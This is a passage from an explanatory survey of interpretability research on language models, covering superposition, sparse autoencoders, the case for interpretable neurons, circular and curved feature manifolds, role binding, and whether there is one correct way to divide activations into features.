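Activation spaces in real networks have far more than two dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with d. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features a layer can store if later layers also have to read them.

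They consider m features, of which at most k are on at once, and ask how many dimensions are enough. The answer depends on how the reading is done:

| Way of reading | Dimensions needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | no more than k log(m/k) |
| One dot product for each feature | between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m |

The nonlinear result comes from earlier work on *compressed sensing*, which recovers a signal from few measurements by relying on most of the signal being zero. The three directions show why this can do better than dot products. When features 1 and 2 are on, the dot products give 0.5 for each. A nonlinear method could search for strengths that reproduce the activation (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 work, as do 2, 2 and 1. If strengths can't be negative, the combination with the smallest total is 1, 1 and 0, which is correct.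 But a layer of neurons can't carry out this search in a single step.

The k² factor for dot products is new. The total interference from k active features stays below a tolerance ε if any two directions overlap by less than ε/k. Random directions satisfy this in about (log m)/(ε/k)² dimensions, which is proportional to k² log m when ε is fixed. The harder part of the proof shows that no other arrangement of directions needs far fewer dimensions. For features that are either on or off, adding a constant to each reading and setting negative results to zero doesn't reduce the number much either.

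Doubling the number of features that can be on at once therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed, while doubling the total number of features barely increases it. With ten features on at once and a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction in the proof needs about 22,000 dimensions for a million features and about 33,000 for a billion.

These figures are larger than the width of many real models, partly because Garg and colleagues set a strict standard. They assume that an activation is exactly a sum of feature vectors with strengths between −1 and 1, and they require every reading to be within ε of the truth for every possible combination of k features. A working model could tolerate occasional errors. In 2,880 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. If 100 other features were on at full strength, their effects on a reading would mostly cancel,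 leaving a typical error of about 0.2. The theorem shows that the hypothesis is compatible with a very large number of features, but not that training finds a good arrangement or that real activations are sums of this kind.

Interference also makes models harder to understand. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, Anthropic, 2025) calls it a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it produced one particular output.

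### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores features in superposition, looking at individual neurons will not reveal them, and training a probe requires choosing a feature in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network used to search for feature directions without labels. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time.

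The *encoder* takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's reading vector and cᵢ is a constant, usually one that keeps weak interference from registering. The *decoder* then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis written as a program. The reading vector eᵢ and the direction dᵢ may differ, for the same reason that reading and steering vectors may differ in Park and colleagues' account. Garg and colleagues note that people have been confused about which vector is a feature's "true" direction, and they answer that a feature can have both.

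Researchers collect activations from the model on a large amount of text, keep the model's weights fixed, and train the SAE to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. An SAE that has learned the three directions from the triangle can rebuild the activation (1, 0) perfectly with strengths of 1, 0 and 0, but also with 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first set of strengths and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature. Researchers also have to limit the lengths of the directions dᵢ, because otherwise tiny strengths and very long directions could make the penalty negligible without changing the rebuilt activation.

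If λ is too small, many features are on at once and they are hard to interpret, but if it is too large, the SAE discards information. The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. For a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE's estimate is 0.9. Because the encoder has only one linear step and a cut at zero, it can't perform the search that separates features 1 and 2 in the triangle. It relies on features being sparse, as the model does.

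Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers read the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. A label such as "words beginning with w" should predict where the feature is active in new text. Checking only the passages with the highest activity can mislead, because the feature may also respond weakly to many unrelated things.

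Researchers can also test a feature's label by steering. To set feature i to a chosen strength t, they add (t − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation and run the rest of the model. If the label is right, the output should change to match the label. Successful steering does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two groups showed in 2023 that the method worked on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer. They broke down its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and found that the features were better units of analysis than the neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) found interpretable features in small models such as Pythia-70M. Both results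 supported the idea that polysemantic neurons come from superposition, though the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would scale by training SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The best known was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model steer its answers towards the bridge. Others seemed to correspond to security flaws in computer code, flattery and deception. These results gave much stronger evidence than earlier work that interpretable directions exist in large models. However, finding a feature for deception does not show that a model is deceiving anyone, because the feature could also be active when the model reads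 a story about a liar.

By 2026, researchers had used SAE features to explain how language models write poems and answer simple questions. Garg and colleagues call the features highly interpretable and say they capture much of the information in the activations. Researchers still dispute whether SAE features are the units the model itself uses. Yao and colleagues point out that sparsity reduces the number of ways to divide up an activation but generally leaves more than one.

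Lee and colleagues object that many papers cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify using an SAE without testing the hypothesis for the model and layer in question. Using an SAE doesn't test the hypothesis, because the decoder can only add directions together and will return a list of them whatever form the model's representations take. If the hypothesis fails in some layer, the features researchers found there are still valid observations, but a nonlinear method might have described the same activations better.

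## Two rival views: concepts as single neurons and as curved shapes

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume that a layer represents concepts as straight directions rather than as individual neurons. Some critics now argue that most neurons do each represent one recognisable concept, so a sparse autoencoder isn't needed to find them. Others think a single direction is too simple to represent concepts such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle.

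### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early researchers found many neurons in image classifiers that matched recognisable concepts, which suggested that people could explain a network one neuron at a time. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made this look hopeless. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic wrote that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

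Ratings from 2023 supported this impression. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons automatically and found only about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

Superposition seemed to explain these results. It implied that each neuron would respond to a nearly arbitrary set of things, so studying neurons one at a time would reveal little.

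### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped find the best-known example of superposition in a real network. He now argues in an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers misread the evidence.

The example came from InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 that a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that pattern. The dog neurons were therefore not storing "car", if a representation has to be used to count as one. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

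Losing the example doesn't refute the theory, since Elhage and colleagues' small artificial networks still used superposition. A more informative experiment tested InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had been interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

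Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, but weaker evidence about language models, which probably have far more concepts to store than a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories.

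For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole*. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

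If this is how neurons come to respond to several things, a researcher might be able to guess a neuron's secondary responses from its main one. Under superposition, the main response would give no basis for a guess. But it is easy to invent a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact, so the explanation is most convincing when someone has watched the neuron's responses develop, as Cammarata did, or has predicted a secondary response before finding it.

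### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be for a rater to count it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A rater who ignores weak activations will find that a neuron responds to fewer kinds of things than a rater who includes them. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of neurons did not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things.

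The tool that raters use also affects the score. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it was often active just before the word "boat", and the tool showed raters only the text before that word. Since the 2023 ratings used different models, tools and criteria, the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on a single score and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

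In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on a rater's judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many groups of neurons and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In every run they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations make neurons look messy, but most of these activations evidently have little effect on the output.

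They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. One neuron, for example, responds to the percent sign in talk of "the 1%" who own much of the wealth. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. That test is fairly easy, because the comparison was with random text, most of which even a vague description would rule out. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

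A neuron can also seem simpler when judged by its effects than by what activates it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

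Neurons are also useful in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that tracing a computation through MLP neurons gives explanations as sparse as tracing it through SAE features. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as vectors from trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

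### The replies

Two replies from November 2026 criticise the evidence for clean neurons without defending superposition directly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose with model size in three other families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

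A full account of one prediction by a large model may therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe. That would make the whole computation hard to understand, but it isn't evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. So far, inneratom-ai has not finished a study that tests the 90% figure.

According to the same reply, neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router, the neurons in two such models looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

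The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), begins with the purpose of interpretability. Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody expected, so it matters which prompts researchers use to test their descriptions. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that cause the most concern.

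### What clean neurons would change

Nearly all of these findings fit the direction view, because a neuron has a direction. Its output is a fixed vector multiplied by a strength, like each term in the sum that defines the linear representation hypothesis. If Cammarata is right, researchers could read many of the directions they want from the model's weights.

Researchers would have to give up the explanation that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, and with it the main reason to train an SAE on an MLP layer. Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, lists three ways a neuron could be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons.

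Conversely, the residual stream could contain superposition even if every neuron responded to only one concept. According to inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Unless huge numbers of neurons write the same things, their output vectors must overlap.

Researchers could compare the two views fairly by taking neurons, SAE features and random directions from the same layer and having the same judge describe them all without knowing which is which. They could then check whether each description predicts activity in new text, using the same threshold for all. They could test superposition more directly by looking for a later component that reads a concept from a combination of neurons, none of which stands for that concept. The car circuit did not show such a component.

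### The days of the week as a circle

Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. Sunday is then next to Monday, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees from any day. If the days lay along a line, adding two days to Saturday would go past the end of the line.

Representing the day of the week as a position on a circle takes two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If the days are evenly spaced and Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62, so a probe that reads only the cosine can't tell them apart.

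Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that don't split into simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation divides it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for dog breeds. A circular feature isn't reducible, because its two coordinates are usually both nonzero and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

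Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. For some groups, the rebuilt activations formed circles with the days or months in order. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

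In Mistral and Llama, they then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases like "very late on Monday" produced activations shifted towards Tuesday.

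The evidence for these circles is good, but there may not be many of them. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't say whether such features are rare or their search was too weak.

### How a model counts characters

A better case for curves comes from a task that a model learns without anyone setting it. In emails, source code and old documents, lines often break at a fixed width. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters on the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, the lines are up to 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum." The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after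 it, but only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters on the line, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Such a curve is a *manifold*, a shape along which a quantity varies continuously. A linear probe can still explain 98.5% of the variation in the count, because the curve also advances steadily in one direction. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

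The researchers tested the curve with two interventions. Ablating its six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, only within that subspace, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A single straight line would work poorly for comparing the character count with the line width, because an attention layer compares two quantities with a dot product. In one dimension, the dot product multiplies them, so the result keeps growing as either quantity grows. On a circle, it depends on the difference between two angles. Suppose each character counts for 2 degrees, so 42 characters are at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If a component first turns the count by 16 degrees, the dot product is highest when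 the line of text is eight characters short of the width, whatever the width is.

Gurnee and colleagues found components that do something very similar on the real curve. Several use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. A curve also keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activation for 150 characters far longer than the activation for one.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict how to disrupt it. Some of the components that attend to the last line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt diverted these components from the last line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

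Other models don't always use such clean curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested three smaller models on four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and number size. They found one-dimensional curves when a model could work out the quantity from individual tokens, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations when it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning.

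### A theory of the curves

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose a general account of how such shapes relate to concepts. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted across the end of the year if that is shorter. Their first hypothesis is that each value corresponds to one point on the manifold and that nearby values correspond to nearby points. Dates should then form a loop and years an open curve.

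Their second hypothesis is that when two values are a short distance d apart, the *cosine similarity* of their representations depends only on d. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product. To a first approximation it is then 1 − cd², where c is a positive constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product, or 2cd² here, so the two points are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many short steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. But the straight-line distance between two distant points may be a poor measure of how far apart the values are.

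Real data supported the first hypothesis. The vectors that an OpenAI model assigns to colour names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century formed a bent curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. However, a researcher has to choose the distance for each concept. If the lengths don't match, either the theory or the chosen distance could be wrong.

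The theory also suggests why the curves bend more than they need to. If a layer stores a number z along a line, a later neuron's dot product can only rise or fall steadily with z. If the layer stores both z and z², a dot product with the weights 1 and −1 gives z − z², which is highest at z = 0.5. So the extra bends let later layers respond most strongly to the middle of a range with a single dot product.

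### Steering along a curve

If a concept has a curved shape, the straight path between two of its values should pass through activations the model never produces. If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about a fifth as far from the centre as either day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using days, months, letters and ages.

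For each task, they averaged the activations for every answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating the probabilities of the possible answers as a point in a second space. Then they checked whether answers that were far apart in one space were far apart in the other. These are the correlations with distance along the output curve:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
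|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. They also searched for changes to the activation that would make the output pass smoothly through the days, and the path they found followed the activation curve.

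One way to defend the hypothesis that concepts are directions is to relax it. Engels et al. and Modell et al. still describe an activation as a sum of features, but they let each feature vary within a small subspace instead of giving each concept one fixed vector and one strength.

The other reply is that every day has its own direction. Patching in another day would then work, and a straight path from Monday to Thursday would weaken Monday and strengthen Thursday without passing through Tuesday, much as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. But seven unrelated directions would leave every pair of days equally far apart, which doesn't fit the circle. If neighbouring days have overlapping directions, the directions themselves trace out the curve.

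A researcher could test the two accounts against each other by fitting the curve for ages without any examples of 30, then moving the activation to the point on the curve where 30 should fall. If the model answers "30", the model represents age as a continuous quantity. A list of separate directions gives no way to predict the activation for a value missing from the list.

Curved shapes don't rule out clean neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned features that are each active over their own range of counts along the character-counting curve. Neurons can divide up a curved shape in the same way. In image classifiers, for example, different neurons detect curves at different angles. Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis of Goodfire co-wrote both the companion paper on neurons and the paper on steering along curves. Their colleague Dan Balsam said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's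 *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model. He considers MLP layers already fairly easy to study, but thinks the residual stream needs a method that finds whole subspaces.

### Binding words to roles

Another problem with directions is that adding them together loses word order. If a model represented "the actor will see the chef" by adding a vector for each word, it would represent "the chef will see the actor" the same way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models instead bind each *filler*, such as "actor", to a *role*, such as subject. This decades-old idea is called a tensor product representation.

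To bind a filler to a role, multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. Let "actor" be (1, 2) and "chef" be (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Adding the grids for the two words puts the subject in the first column and the object in the second:

| Sentence | Plain sum of the words | Grid, first row | Grid, second row |
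|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (4, 3) | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| The chef will see the actor | (4, 3) | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0) recovers the subject, which is (1, 2) in the first sentence and (3, 1) in the second. The method also works when the role vectors don't line up with the columns, as long as none of them is a combination of the others.

Zhang and McCoy fitted filler and role vectors to the activations of several models. In small networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers, replacing the real activation with their reconstruction still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences in three large language models, the reconstruction explained more than 60% of the variation in the activations. They also used the fitted vectors to calculate linear probes, SAEs and patches that worked about as well as the usual versions.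 However, the sentences all had the same form, and the researchers chose the roles themselves.

The direction view can account for most of this by giving "actor as subject" and "actor as object" separate directions. Zhang and McCoy's calculated SAEs have one feature for each pair of word and role, and their patches change the activation by adding a vector, as steering does. But separate directions don't explain why the two should have anything in common. For the 77 occupations and five verbs in these sentences, a list of pairs needs 159 directions, while binding needs only 82 word vectors and three role vectors, and the difference would be far larger for a whole language.

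The two accounts also make different predictions about new combinations. If a model binds words to roles, a researcher should be able to calculate the direction for "chef" as an object from the model's activations for "chef" as a subject and other words as objects, without having recorded any for "chef" as an object. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some pairs out when fitting their vectors, and the reconstruction still worked for those pairs. A stronger test would add the calculated direction to a language model's activation and check whether the model then answers as if the chef were the one being seen.

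## Whether there is one correct way to divide activations into concepts

A researcher might describe the activation for "the actor will see the chef" as two words bound to two roles, or as two features, "actor as subject" and "chef as object". Either description can reproduce the same activation values. If nothing about the network favours one over the other, the claim that it represents "actor as subject" partly reflects the researcher's choice of method.

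The problem is most serious for claims that a model lacks a particular feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a common hope that researchers will list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that it will never lie. If the list depends on which tool is used, another tool might find a feature for deception that the first one missed.

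Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network that generalises contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over the representations it has learned. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists can be right or wrong about even though nobody sees them. A researcher's explanation is faithful if it matches the network's activations at every layer, not just its outputs. That standard excludes many explanations, but it doesn't obviously single out one set of features, because two sets may reconstruct the same activations equally well.

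Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a single correct division would need units that are unique, complete (with nothing left out) and atomic (with no smaller parts). They call such units *canonical*. Most tests of whether they exist use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active features at a time.

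### Different random starts

Training an autoencoder begins with random weights. If a layer had one set of features and the method could find it, every random start should lead to the same set. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders from different random starts, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by reading vector and once by direction, maximizing the overall similarity each time. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

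Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

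A larger experiment makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature's direction reappeared across runs. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the matching rule was looser and the model was different. Removing unstable features barely affected the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four for every stable feature removed in the comparison. The unstable features were also more often about spelling, such as a particular word fragment.

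More training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace in each run.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. In the plane, each run found its own mixture of directions, and a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The circle of weekdays should cause the same problem, since no pair of axes through a circle is better than any other. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

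Stability across runs is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Only 0.3% of the features in an older type of autoencoder were unstable, but it captured less of the variation in the activations than the main type did at similar sparsity (83% compared with 89%). Every run of a method has the same built-in biases, so the runs could agree because of those biases rather than the network.

### Larger dictionaries

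Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder learns, and that number affects which features appear. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which a larger autoencoder split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text. If larger autoencoders only split features in this way, autoencoders of different sizes would represent the same concepts at different levels of detail.

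Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller autoencoders find a complete list of features by moving features into them from larger autoencoders for GPT-2. Adding some of these features made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so they carried information the smaller autoencoders lacked. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 had nothing close to it. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder.

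Other features in the larger autoencoders combined several from the smaller ones, and the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, so the activation for a blue square is (1, 1). Separate features need strengths of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Three colours and three shapes take six separate features or nine combined ones. A large autoencoder has room for the nine and gets a smaller penalty by learning them, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

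Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, to see whether features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

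This is good evidence that many features in large autoencoders aren't atomic in a geometric sense, but weaker evidence about the model. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a later layer might still use the "Einstein" direction in one step, even if that direction can be split into parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise choosing an autoencoder size to suit the task.

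### Readable features in random networks

One possible way to choose between divisions is to ask which has features that people can understand. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether understandable features show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature.

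In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, because any one word is rare, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity.

The trained models' features did become more abstract in later layers, responding to a wider range of words, while the random models' features stayed tied to one word or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test also separated the two cases sharply, because few features recurred across runs on a random GPT-2. So a good description is poor evidence that a feature belongs to the correct division, but a feature that is also abstract and reproducible is less likely to come from the text alone.

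### When two representations count as the same

Researchers need to decide which differences matter before they can ask whether two divisions differ. Yao and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a family of claims because it doesn't specify which ones do. One researcher may treat two representations as the same if rotating one gives the other. A second may also allow changes of scale, and a third any reversible linear map, including one that stretches the space in only some directions. The more changes a researcher allows, the fewer measurements stay the same under all of them. Rotation preserves distances and angles, a change of scale preserves only angles, and stretching in only some directions preserves neither, though a linear probe still works if it is adjusted to match.

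Researchers can't always choose freely, because some changes leave the whole model's behaviour exactly as it was. An attention layer decides where to take information from by computing the dot product of a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier position. Suppose someone edits the weights so that the first entry of every query doubles and the first entry of every key halves:

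| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| First key | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second key | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Dot products of the query with the two keys | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the two keys | 0.6 | 0 |

The dot products are unchanged, so the model's output is the same. But the keys, which were fairly similar, are now perpendicular. If we call two concepts "unrelated" when their keys are perpendicular, whether they are unrelated depends on which set of weights we examine, even though both sets compute the same function. Yao and colleagues point out that one method for saving memory, which discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, could discard different words in two such versions of a model.

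One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, and the angles between directions are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that any broader claim requires showing that the angles stay the same across training runs. Their example also doesn't apply to the residual stream, where most of the evidence for directions comes from. Still, some disputes about the right division are probably about what would count as a different division.

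### Measuring whether networks agree

If separately trained networks ended up with the same representations, that would suggest that the task and the data determine them. One way to check is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the networks' distances between activations for every pair of inputs. For *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), researchers instead subtract the average activation and make a table for each network of the dot products between every pair. Calling the tables K and L and treating each as one long vector, the score is their cosine similarity:

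CKA = K·L/(‖K‖‖L‖)

A third approach compares neighbours. For example, it finds the ten inputs closest to a given input in each network and measures what share of them the networks have in common.

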